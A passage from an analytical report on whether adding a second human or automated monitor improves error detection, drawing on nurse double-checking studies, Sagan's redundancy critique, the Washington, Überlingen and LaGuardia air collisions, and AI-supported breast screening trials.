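Most of these experiments lasted 45 to 90 minutes and used students or other volunteers. Onnasch told Brewer Gillham (2023), in *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, that motivation tends to fall much further on long shifts with routine work and little feedback. Professionals, however, have more at stake. Most pairs also could not talk to each other. Real colleagues can question each other's decisions, but they can also persuade each other that nothing is wrong.

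Hospitals provide evidence from everyday work, although a nurse who double-checks a medicine is checking a colleague rather than a machine. In a study by Westbrook and colleagues (2021), trained observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave more than 5,100 doses. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check most of the medicines independently, without the first nurse saying what the answer should be. Of the 3,563 doses that required this, 36 (1 percent) received an independent check. For another 92.5 percent, the nurses shared information during the check. The remaining 6.5 percent had an incomplete check or none.

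The error rate was about 72 per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without one. These rates are high because they count any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. After adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the researchers found no significant association between double-checking and errors. But only 231 doses lacked a complete double check, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower odds of an error to 21 percent higher. The study provides much stronger evidence that independent checks are rare than that shared checks fail to reduce errors.

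For medicines that did not require a double check, nurses chose to do one about a quarter of the time, and the odds of an error were 29 percent lower when they did. They may have asked for help when they were unsure, which would make the second check more useful. But because the nurses decided which doses to check, something else about those doses could explain the difference.

*Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) argues for ending mandatory double-checking and describes a later experiment in which nurses were 10 percent less likely to detect planted errors in pairs than alone. This figure seems to be for each nurse rather than for the pair. In the same trial, which involved 82 nurses in simulated wards, pairs who checked independently detected 78 percent of the errors between them, compared with 66 percent for one nurse. If the two nurses had worked as hard as they did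 alone and their misses had been unrelated, they would have detected about 89 percent, so the pairs achieved roughly half of the possible gain.

Only experienced nurses benefited from checking in pairs, with their detection rate rising from 63 to 83 percent. Among nurses with less than five years' experience, pairs detected 67 percent of errors and individuals 73 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. These nurses detected 26 percent more errors when checking alone than when checking first in a pair. They may have relied on the second checker, which the first inspectors in Cymek's image searches did not do.

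Second checks also take time that nurses could spend on patients. Westbrook says each one takes six to nine minutes, and cites a study of an American children's intensive-care unit that saw no rise in errors or deaths after it dropped mandatory double checks. The study covered 4,417 children over 40 months, but it compared a single unit before and after the change, so it cannot rule out other influences. Westbrook has also formed a coalition to end mandatory checks. A systematic review by Koyama and colleagues (2020), *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reaches the more cautious conclusion that there is too little evidence either way. Only three of the studies it covered reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from shared ones.

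*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a later review, recommends that the second nurse work from the original order and finish their own check before looking at the first nurse's. Nurses told Westbrook's team that independent checks were not feasible on busy wards. Hospitals might do better to require fewer double checks and make sure those are independent.

### Sagan's case against redundancy

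After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials and experts called for more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan replied in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make a facility less secure. He gave three reasons: a single cause can defeat several guards at once, guards may shirk because they rely on each other, and an organisation that feels better protected may take greater risks.

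Common causes limit what a second monitor can add, but redundancy backfires only if the added person also brings a new danger, such as a guard who helps an attacker. The experiments include no such danger, but they show that the strength of common causes varies. Strangers searching the same images missed targets almost independently. The nurses on the Sydney wards usually told each other what they expected to find, which gives both the same error if the first is wrong. Skitka's pilots and co-pilots relied on the same aid, but nobody can calculate how closely their misses were related without separate records of what each saw.

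The evidence on shirking is better. Sagan calculated what would happen if each added person reduced everyone's reliability by about 15 percent. According to Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, he found that crews of two or three would do better than one person, but larger crews would eventually do worse. The 25 percent reductions in the simulated plant were larger than Sagan assumed, though neither experiment showed a pair doing worse than an individual.

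Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, models the incentive to shirk. Let F be the chance that the machine fails and B the penalty that every monitor suffers if nobody notices. Each of n monitors chooses a miss rate p, at a cost in effort c(p) that rises as p falls. A monitor stops trying harder when the extra effort costs as much as the penalty it is likely to prevent:

F × B × pⁿ⁻¹ = −c′(p).

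Suppose that halving the miss rate always takes the same additional effort, so that c(p) = −k ln p for some constant k. Then −c′(p) is k/p, and the chance of an undetected failure, F × pⁿ, equals k/B however many monitors there are. Adding a second person only divides the same total effort, so each person looks once where one person alone would have looked twice.

If the burden of extra effort rises faster than this, adding people helps. With c(p) = k(1/p − 1), if a lone monitor would miss 10 percent of failures, two monitors would each miss 22 percent and together miss 4.6 percent. If the burden rises more slowly, each person relaxes so much that the pair does worse than the lone monitor, as Sagan feared.

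Cheng's model fits the results from the simulated plant reasonably well, because people relaxed and the pairs gained little. It does not fit the blinded checks, in which people knew they had a partner but worked as hard as before. In the model, everyone suffers the same penalty when the team fails. If each person instead answers for their own misses, a colleague's presence no longer reduces the incentive to check, which would explain why individual feedback worked.

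Riskier operation, Sagan's remaining concern, could cancel the benefit of a second monitor even if both monitors stay alert and independent. If a second person halves the share of failures that go unnoticed, but the plant then runs its machine so hard that it fails twice as often, the number of unnoticed failures stays the same. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security force that grew according to Sagan's assumptions, and the results supported two of his three hypotheses, including the one about common causes. The simulation did not test whether guards or plant managers behave as Sagan assumed.

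The experiments with two checkers cannot test riskier operation either, because participants had no control over how fast the machine ran or how close it came to its limits. The nearest result comes from Cymek's unblinded search, in which first inspectors knew that a colleague would review their marks. They raised 3.8 false alarms on average, compared with 1.6 for people working alone, though the difference could be due to chance. Marking doubtful spots more freely is sensible if a colleague can remove the marks, but letting a machine keep running in a doubtful state because a colleague is watching would be much more dangerous. Researchers would need records of operators' decisions before and after a staffing change to find out whether this happens.

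## Air traffic control with one controller on two positions

A control tower has more layers of monitoring than the pairs in these experiments, since several controllers, a supervisor and an automatic alarm can all monitor the same traffic. They mostly monitor aircraft flown by people rather than machines running on their own, but the question of what each extra layer adds is the same.

Controllers work at *positions*, each with its own duties and usually its own radio frequency. A supervisor can combine two positions under one controller when traffic is light. On the evening of 29 January 2025, one controller at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport was handling both airplanes and helicopters when an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. The evidence comes mainly from the NTSB's *Midair Collision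 over the Potomac River* (2026). The agency's chair, Jennifer Homendy, gave Congress its full analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

### The last two minutes

The *local controller* directed airplanes taking off and landing, and the *helicopter controller* directed helicopters crossing the airport's airspace. One controller was doing both jobs that evening, and an *assistant local controller* had to watch for conflicts and point them out to him. The *operations supervisor* ran the tower and decided when to combine or split positions.

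About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew that the jet was circling to land on runway 33, which few arrivals used, but static kept the crew from hearing the word "circling". The helicopter's instructor pilot said he had the jet in sight and asked for *visual separation*, in which a pilot watches the other aircraft and keeps clear of it. The controller approved the request. The aircraft were still about 6.5 nautical miles apart, and the NTSB concluded that the instructor had probably picked out the wrong airplane among several points of light.

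The tower's conflict alert activated 26 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart. About six seconds later, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight, then told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch during the instruction, blocking most of it. The instructor again reported an aircraft in sight, and the controller again approved visual separation. The controller was talking to another airplane's crew when the helicopter and jet collided at about 280 feet.

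### Twelve aircraft on two frequencies

A controller has to prevent collisions between pairs of aircraft, and n aircraft form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The table shows the NTSB's counts of aircraft on the controller's frequencies and the number of pairs for each count.

| Time before collision | Aircraft | Helicopters among them | Possible pairs | Pairs of one airplane and one helicopter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
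| 20 min | 8 | 3 | 28 | 15 |
| 13 min | 10 | 5 | 45 | 25 |
| 7 min | 8 | 4 | 28 | 16 |
| 3.5 min | 10 | 4 | 45 | 24 |
| 1.5 min | 12 | 5 | 66 | 35 |

The number of aircraft rose by half in five and a half minutes, and the number of pairs more than doubled. Many of these pairs could not have collided, and four of the seven airplanes in the last row were on the ground. Still, the growth in pairs helps explain why a few more aircraft can make the job much harder.

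The controller and the pilots exchanged 29 transmissions in the last two minutes before the collision, and radio calls took up 60 percent of that time. The controller later said he had started to feel "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision. He had thought about asking for someone to take over the helicopters, but decided against it after one of them left the airspace. He said he would have asked if two more had arrived.

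The NTSB thinks the controller probably felt overwhelmed again near the end, although he remembered the workload as decreasing. It found nothing in the tower's procedures or training documents about when a controller should ask for relief, so he had to notice that he was overloaded and find time to ask for help when he had the least attention to spare.

### The assistant and the supervisor

The assistant was the closest the tower had to a second parallel monitor, because she had to watch the same traffic at the same time as the controller and speak up. But when a supervisor combined the two positions, she also had to monitor the helicopter frequency. She told investigators that she had been writing down what the helicopters were doing.

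Accounts of the assistant's interview differ on when she began writing. In Homendy's account, the assistant was already writing when she heard the alert and the controller's question to the helicopter. In the final report's summary, she turned to her notes after hearing the controller tell the crew to pass behind the jet. If so, she may have thought the instruction had resolved the conflict. Either way, the NTSB concluded that she should have been watching the aircraft and left the notes until traffic eased. She usually worked as a traffic management coordinator and had spent only 1 hour and 37 minutes as an assistant in the previous month.

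The supervisor monitored the controllers, and only he could reduce their workload by splitting the positions. He had been supervising for almost two and a half hours without a break and had been working in the tower for more than four hours. He was listening to the controller over a loudspeaker and looking out of the window. He saw the collision but did not remember hearing the alert.

His account of the evening suggests that he was not following the traffic closely. He said the tower had been working one helicopter at a time in the previous hour, but the recordings show three to five. On a scale of 1 to 5, he rated the complexity of the traffic at 2, while the controller rated it 3 or 4 and the assistant rated it 4. About ten minutes before the collision, he agreed to drop a request for wider spacing between arriving airplanes. That decision fits his belief that traffic was easy, but it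 did not cause the accident, because the jet was already in its place in the queue.

The NTSB attributes the supervisor's lack of awareness to complacency and to spending too long at his post. For the second claim, it cites Thackray and Touchstone's radar experiment, in which students became slower at spotting conflicts during a two-hour watch. This is weak support because watching one screen has little in common with listening to a room, and nobody measured the supervisor's alertness. His mistaken picture of the traffic is better evidence, although people also misremember the minutes before a disaster.

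Under the controllers' union agreement, employees should not work more than two hours without a break, but this limit did not apply to supervisors. The interviews do not show whether any of the three relaxed because colleagues were also watching, as people did in some of the experiments with pairs.

### An alarm that people often hear

The conflict alert was an automated check on the whole team. Its software applies three tests to radar tracks; some predict where aircraft are going, and others use only their current positions. An alert sounds and looks the same whichever test triggers it, so the controller has to work out how serious it is. Controllers told the NTSB that they often received alerts for aircraft that were already moving apart. The system produced five separate alerts in the 18 minutes before the collision.

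Homendy cites a 2007 study in which Allendoerfer and colleagues examined 607 alerts from 22 American air traffic facilities. They estimated that 81 to 87 percent were *nuisance alerts*, which gave controllers no useful information. Controllers near airports did not respond to 44 percent of alerts, and no operational errors occurred in those cases. In 67 percent of the cases where controllers did act, they had started before the alert.

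Even a well-made alarm can have this record, because dangerous encounters are rare. If 10 of 10,000 encounters are dangerous, a system that detects all 10 and gives a false alarm for 0.5 percent of the rest produces about 60 alerts, of which about 50, or 83 percent, are false.

As with rare targets in a search, the right response depends on how much harm each error does. If one alert in six is real, responding at once is worthwhile when the harm it prevents in a real conflict is more than five times the harm of interrupting other work for a false alert. A midair collision is far worse than a delayed answer to another pilot, so the controller should normally respond at once even if most alerts are false. But controllers also learn from experience that alerts are usually harmless. Through this *alarm desensitisation*, each harmless alert makes it feel safer to finish the current conversation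 first, although ignoring a real one would be just as dangerous as before. Heavy traffic probably makes the effect worse, because more pairs of aircraft can set off the alarm and the controller has more conversations to finish.

Desensitisation explains less of this controller's behaviour than one might expect, because he responded about six seconds after the alert, having just finished an exchange with another helicopter. In a study that Homendy cites, expert tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds on average to detect abnormal events, depending on the event. But his response was weak. He asked the crew a question they had already answered and did not tell them where the jet was. Under the rules, he should have given both crews a safety alert with the other aircraft's position and, if possible, an instruction to turn, climb or descend.

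The NTSB suggests that he chose the question because it took less thought than composing an alert. A warning that conveyed how serious the conflict was might have prompted a stronger response. Desensitisation fits the supervisor better, since he could not remember the alert.

The jet had its own automated cross-check, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS). Its first stage announces "Traffic, traffic", and its second commands the pilots to climb or descend. The crew heard the first stage about 20 seconds before the collision, but they had been trained not to manoeuvre on that warning alone. They never received a command from the second stage because it does not operate below 900 feet during descent, largely to limit nuisance alerts near airports. In simulations of the accident with a newer system, allowing the second stage to work down to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near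 collision by more than 90 percent, assuming the pilots obeyed the command.

### One rise in traffic, several weaker checks

The final increase in traffic affected almost every layer.

| Layer | Effect of more traffic |
|---|---|
| Local controller | More pairs to follow and less time between radio calls |
| Assistant | More helicopters to write notes about and a second frequency to monitor |
| Conflict alert | More pairs of aircraft that could set it off |
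| Radio | More calls that blocked one another |
| The jet's crew | An airplane taking off across their path, which they had to watch while landing |

Unlike the others, the supervisor had too little to do, so in principle he was well placed to notice that they were overloaded. He seems to have missed it because of the inattention that comes with a long, uneventful watch.

An invented example shows what a shared load does to the arithmetic. Suppose three layers each miss 2 percent of conflicts in light traffic and 30 percent in heavy traffic, and a tenth of all conflicts occur in heavy traffic. Each layer misses 4.8 percent overall. If their misses were independent, all three would miss about 1 conflict in 10,000. In fact they miss

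0.9 × 0.02³ + 0.1 × 0.3³ = 0.0027,

or 27 in 10,000, nearly all of them in heavy traffic.

A fourth layer with the same weakness would reduce the 27 to about 8. Halving each of the three layers' miss rates in heavy traffic would reduce it to between 3 and 4. With these numbers, lightening the existing monitors' load helps more than adding another monitor with the same load. The figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured miss rates for a real tower team, but they help explain why splitting two positions can be worth more than adding a person to the room.

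### What the NTSB put first

The tower team was not the main cause of the accident. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins its statement of probable cause with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, which also employs the controllers. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, had not reviewed it regularly and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. The statement then lists, in order, the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, and the tower team's high workload and loss of situation awareness.

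The route's geometry supports this order. A helicopter flying along the eastern shore at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below an airplane approaching runway 33, and altimeter errors alone could exceed that distance. Of 523 helicopter flights along this part of the route, 260 went above the maximum height at some point. Radar data show that helicopters on this route or an adjoining one came within 500 feet of an airplane 348 times between 2018 and early 2025.

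After a near collision at the same place in 2013, controllers in the tower's helicopter working group had proposed moving or closing the route, but the FAA did not act. With a safer route, controllers would have had far fewer conflicts between aircraft to detect.

Three qualified controllers and a trainee were on a break, and the supervisor acknowledged that he had enough staff to split the positions, so the tower did not combine them for lack of people. Under the tower's procedures, the helicopter position "should normally be de-combined" until 9:30 p.m. on weekdays. The positions had been combined since 3:40 p.m. when the collision happened at 8:48 p.m. on a Wednesday.

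The rule had weakened over the years. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Soper, 2026) traces its wording from "must be open" in 2016 to "must normally be decombined" in 2023 and "should normally be decombined" in 2024. The tower had also stopped requiring supervisors to log when they combined the positions, and later stopped requiring them to record why.

### The case for combining positions

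Some controllers preferred to work the two positions together. One told the NTSB that when helicopter traffic was light, combining them removed the "back and forth" with a colleague and helped him "build a bigger picture". Another valued the extra set of eyes and less crowded frequency of separate positions, but also saw having less to coordinate as an advantage of combining them. A third thought combining them could weaken a controller's awareness by constantly dividing their attention between airplanes and helicopters.

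Both views are reasonable given the pair counts. If one controller had taken the 7 airplanes and another the 5 helicopters, 35 of the 66 pairs would have included one of each. The tower's procedures made the helicopter controller responsible for keeping helicopters away from arriving and departing airplanes, so that controller would have had to follow airplanes a colleague was directing and hear from that colleague about any late change of runway. With one or two helicopters, this coordination could easily take more work than the split saves. With five, having fewer radio calls and aircraft per controller probably matters more.

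The NTSB concluded that the positions should have been separate at the time of the accident, given the amount and complexity of the traffic. It was more cautious about the effect, finding that with separate positions the helicopter crew "might have received" an earlier and better warning. This caution seems right, because although a dedicated helicopter controller could have told the crew exactly where to look for the jet, the instructor pilot had twice claimed to see it, and a second controller might have believed him too.

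The tower also kept two frequencies when it combined the positions, so each crew could hear the controller but not the pilots on the other frequency. On a single frequency, the helicopter crew could have heard the jet's pilots accept runway 33, which would have given them a second chance to learn what the static had hidden. But the channel would have been busier, and more calls would have blocked each other.

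### Überlingen: a colleague who could not get through

In an earlier collision, one controller was covering two workstations with failing equipment. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, published its report in 2004.

Skyguide, a Swiss company, controlled that airspace from Zurich. Two controllers were on the night shift, but one had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years. The other was using two workstations and two frequencies, because he also had to guide a delayed Airbus to a nearby airport. Technicians were working on the radar system, which left him without its visual conflict warning. They had also switched off the main telephone lines to neighbouring control centres, and the backup line was faulty. He spent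 some of the critical minutes trying to telephone the airport.

Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Russian crew to descend, but it was already too late to guarantee the required separation. Eleven seconds after his instruction, an alarm sounded in the control room, but nobody there reported noticing it.

An independent monitor is of little use if he cannot reach anyone able to act. A controller in Karlsruhe, Germany, had a working warning system and received an alert about two minutes before the collision. He was in another building, used other equipment and had none of the Zurich controller's distractions, so his check was about as independent as a human check can be. He tried repeatedly to telephone Zurich but could not get through, and he had no other way to pass on the warning because the two aircraft were not on his frequency.

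TCAS also worked in both aircraft. It commanded the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend, which would have separated them. But the Russian crew kept following the controller's instruction to descend, so both aircraft descended. The BFU listed the Russian crew's descent against the TCAS command and the controller's late detection of the conflict as the immediate causes. Its list of underlying causes included incomplete and partly contradictory rules about TCAS and Skyguide's failure to keep every open workstation staffed at night.

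When two checks disagree, the person receiving their instructions has to know in advance which one to obey. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body that sets aviation standards, later clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS command even if it contradicts a controller's instruction. The airline that operated the Washington jet trained its pilots to do this, but they received no command below 900 feet.

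### LaGuardia: one emergency and two overloaded controllers

On 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport hit a fire truck that was crossing the runway. Both pilots died and six people were seriously injured. The findings so far come from the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) and may change.

Two experienced controllers were on duty, the normal number for that shift. The local controller was responsible for the runways, and the ground controller directed traffic on the taxiways and was also in charge of the tower. Less than six minutes before the collision, someone declared an emergency involving another airplane near a terminal. While the ground controller dealt with it, the local controller handled both radio frequencies. Seven vehicles responding to the emergency set off for the terminal along a route that crossed the runway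 where a jet was landing.

Two minutes after clearing the jet to land, the local controller cleared the trucks to cross in front of it. The jet was then about 130 feet above the ground. Roughly ten seconds later, the controller noticed the mistake and called for the lead truck to stop. A firefighter in the truck heard "stop stop stop" but did not know who the call was for. At the second call, the truck was travelling at about 29 mph and was just over 100 feet from the runway. The jet and the truck collided about four seconds later.

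After the clearance, a second listener would have had hardly any time to catch the error before the controller did. The better opportunity was in the three seconds before the truck's crew repeated the clearance and began to move, or earlier, if a ground controller who was not dealing with the emergency had been handling the trucks.

The airport also had two automated cross-checks that drew on the same surveillance system. One is meant to warn controllers when it predicts a conflict on the runway, which requires reliable tracks of both the aircraft and the vehicle. None of the seven vehicles had a transponder to identify it and report its position. They were so close together that the radar showed them as only two targets, and the system gave no alert.

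The other cross-check was a row of red lights in the taxiway, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as stop lights for crossing traffic. These lights needed only the jet's position, so the missing transponders did not affect them. They came on 13 seconds before the controller cleared the trucks and stayed on for about half a minute, until the lead truck was at the runway's edge. The truck drove past them, and the NTSB has not explained why. The crew may have trusted the controller's permission over the lights, as the Russian crew at Überlingen trusted a controller over TCAS, or they may not have noticed the lights.

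Two days after the collision, Michigan Public (2026) quoted Homendy as saying that investigators had conflicting information about which controller was handling ground traffic. She also said that the agency's air traffic specialists had worried about combined duties on such shifts "for years". The preliminary report settles who was handling ground traffic, but not whether different staffing would have prevented the collision.

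The NTSB's *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026), last updated on 23 April, gives no probable cause. According to Wilder's *ASDE-X Failed To Alert in LaGuardia Runway Collision* (2026), the final report should come 12 to 24 months after the accident.

### What regulators changed

After the Washington collision, the FAA first reduced the danger and the workload. It immediately restricted helicopters near the airport. In February 2025 it cut the maximum arrival rate for the main runway from 36 to 30 an hour in good weather when traffic was landing towards the north. In March it removed the section of helicopter route where the collision had happened. It also stopped using runway 33 and one other runway during certain helicopter operations. In October, a system that spaces arrivals more evenly began limited operation after being unused for at least ten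 years.

In January 2026 the NTSB issued 50 more recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA, which can decline them. Several concern the people who monitor traffic. The NTSB wants limits on how long supervisors work without relief, a tool to help them judge risk as traffic changes, and conflict alerts that differ by severity. It also wants supervisors to record each time they combine another position with the local controller's, and why.

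Splitting positions more often also requires more staff. By January 2026 the FAA had raised the Washington tower's authorised staffing from 28 controllers to 30 and from 6 supervisors to 8. But the number available to work had fallen since the accident, from 25 controllers to 20 and from 4 supervisors to 3.

The most obvious remedy for LaGuardia is to fit emergency vehicles with transponders. FOD News reports that federal regulators had pointed out the gap in vehicle tracking a year before the collision. A transponder would have given the alarm a better chance of working, but it would not have freed either controller from handling the emergency.

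A log of combined positions would not have stopped the LaGuardia collision either, since the local controller took on the second frequency in the middle of an emergency. The log may be mainly useful for research. The NTSB has also asked the FAA to publish a database of close encounters between aircraft. With both, researchers could compare how often aircraft came too close when one controller worked two positions and when two controllers split them, at similar levels of traffic. Nobody can make that comparison for the months before the Washington collision, because the tower there had stopped keeping the log in 2023.

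## Breast screening with two readers, or one and an AI

Breast screening allows the comparison that the control towers could not. Two readers, or readers helped by software, do the same task hundreds of thousands of times, and doctors later diagnose many of the cancers that screening missed. The readers are looking for disease rather than a machine's errors, but once software sorts the images for them, they also serve as a check on the software.

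### Two readers and an arbiter

Most organised screening programmes in Europe use *double reading*, in which two radiologists examine each woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breasts). According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading*, disagreements usually go to a consensus meeting or to *arbitration*, where a third reader or a group decides. If the final decision is that the images look suspicious, the programme *recalls* the woman for further tests.

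Programmes differ in whether the second reader sees the first one's verdict. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, report that English readers were told to work independently but could look up each other's decisions. Only 16 of the 46 centres they studied had systems designed to hide the first verdict. In the Skåne region of Sweden, the second reader routinely sees it.

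*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports what blinded second readers added over 99,013 screenings. The first readers found 616 cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 did not, an average of between six and seven false alarms for each additional cancer.

Arbitration removes many such alarms. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers in the English NHS* reports data on 401,682 women. Among those who had attended before, the first reader wanted to recall 3.90 percent and the second reader 3.61 percent. After arbitration the recall rate was 3.01 percent, lower than either reader's. Double reading with arbitration thus falls between letting either monitor raise the alarm and requiring both to agree. An arbiter can also dismiss a real cancer that only one reader noticed.

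### Reversing the second reader's pile

In England, readers work through mammograms in batches of about 35. If both readers of a batch start at the top and their attention fades, they will both be least attentive to the same women's mammograms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues tested whether reversing the order for one reader would help, in a trial of 1,194,147 women and 360 readers. Software randomly assigned each batch to be read in the same order by both readers or in opposite orders.

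Having the two readers examine the mammograms in opposite orders did not significantly change how many cancers they found. They detected cancer in 0.88 percent of women with opposite orders and 0.87 percent with the same order. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 2 fewer cancers per 10,000 women to 4 more, which excludes the increase of 5 that the trial was designed to detect. Disagreements between the readers did not increase either. The result was the same in the 16 centres that hid the first reader's verdict from the second.

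The likely reason is that readers' detection did not fade, so the reversal had nothing to correct. In an unplanned analysis, the first reader's odds of finding a cancer were almost the same at the fortieth case as at the first. The confidence interval runs from 7 percent lower to 5 percent higher, so a fall of 10 percent, like the one in the first half-hour of Mackworth's clock test, lies just outside it. The share of women that the first reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4 to 4.6 percent. Readers became more selective without missing more cancers, perhaps because they had started by recalling women on very slight evidence.

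A batch takes 20 to 30 minutes, long enough for most of the usual decline in vigilance to appear. But the readers were experienced, set their own pace and could take breaks, and a tumour stays on the screen. The trial is strong evidence against assuming a vigilance decrement in this kind of work, but much weaker evidence about a four-hour watch over a machine that someone else has set running. For designers of redundant checks, the trial also means that staggering two people's fatigue helps only if fatigue causes their misses.

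### How MASAI decides who gets two readers

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary double reading or to reading supported by Transpara, a commercial AI system. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe the procedure in the AI group:

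1. The software gives each examination a score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each score.
2. One radiologist reads the examinations that score 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those that score 10.
3. The radiologist can see the score from the start but first reads the images without further help. For scores of 8 to 10, the radiologist then switches on marks that show where the software found something suspicious.
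4. The software flags the highest-scoring 1 percent or so. Radiologists have instructions to recall these women unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.
5. The radiologist clears the woman, recalls her or refers a difficult case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists. The software cannot clear or recall anyone.

If the software fails to produce a score, two radiologists read the images without it.

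*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) gives the results by score for the first 39,996 women in the AI group.

| AI score | Women | Radiologists | Cancers found | Women per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

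The second radiologist's time therefore went to the 7 percent of women who had 85 percent of the detected cancers. A rough calculation shows why this is efficient. If a second reader always adds 13 percent to the cancers the first one finds, as in the 99,013 blinded screenings, finding one extra cancer takes about 120 second readings among women with a score of 10 and about 7,700 among the rest.

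The sorting also makes cancer rarer in the low-risk pile and more common in the high-risk pile, and the researchers intended to make use of this. They expected radiologists who knew the score to demand more evidence in the low-risk pile, reducing false alarms, and less in the high-risk pile, reducing misses. If both errors are weighted equally and the cancers found represent the true prevalence, an ideal observer's evidence threshold β would be about 160 without sorting, compared with about 13 for a score of 10 and about 5,000 for scores of 1 to 7. A reader therefore has good statistical reasons to dismiss a cancer that the software mistakenly scores low.

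### Cancers found between screenings

An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years. It is the closest thing this field has to a recorded miss. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports MASAI's results on interval cancers, the trial's main outcome. The table combines these with the earlier results, and its interval cancer counts are calculated from the published rates.

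| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings, including consensus meetings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The interval cancer rate was 12 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 percent, so the AI-supported procedure narrowly met their criterion. The trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers, and Gommers and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to show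 this (quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet the AI group had 420 in total and the other group 355, a gap that chance would seldom produce. Some of the 76 extra cancers found at screening would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding such cancers raises the measured sensitivity without preventing any interval cancer. It may still save lives if they would have grown later, and most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours. But some might never have caused harm, and those women would have been treated unnecessarily. Cancer rates at later screenings should help to show how many were harmless.

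Room for improvement was also limited. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening images of 119 women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in 31 percent. If the same share applies to MASAI, only about 29 of the 93 interval cancers after ordinary double reading were visible on the screening images.

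MASAI does not show that the second human reader is useless. It had no group in which one radiologist worked without AI, and none in which two radiologists and the AI read every mammogram. The AI sorted the mammograms, displayed scores and marked the images, and the trial did not separate the effects of these functions. All the reading took place at one Swedish centre, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years of experience.

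### PRAIM and its safety net

The German study PRAIM kept both readers and offered them AI software. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. Each radiologist chose whether to use the AI for each examination. A woman counted in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists used it.

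Before the reading, the software tagged the least suspicious examinations, 59 percent of those in the AI group, as normal. After the reading, if the radiologist had cleared an examination that the software rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompted the radiologist to take a second look.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other group, an increase of 17.6 percent, and the AI group's recall rate was slightly lower. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial provides. They used it more often for examinations that the software classified as normal, and the raw rates, 6.4 and 6.0, are much closer. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this pattern of use and for which radiologists read the images, and a check with a placebo in place of the AI found almost no effect.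 Vara, which makes the software, employs some of the people who wrote the study.

The most useful figures for redundancy concern cases in which human and machine disagreed.

| Disagreement | Examinations | Recalls | Cancers | Recalls per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist cleared, then accepted the AI's alert | 1,077 | 541 | 204 | 2.7 |
| AI tagged normal, radiologist still suspicious | 8,032 | 1,905 | 20 | 95 |

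The software caught far more cancers that radiologists had missed (204) than radiologists caught that the software had missed (20). But the other radiologist might have caught some of the 204 anyway, and the 20 are only those that a radiologist noticed despite the tag. The results cover detection and recall but not interval cancers, so they leave out cancers that both the radiologists and the software missed.

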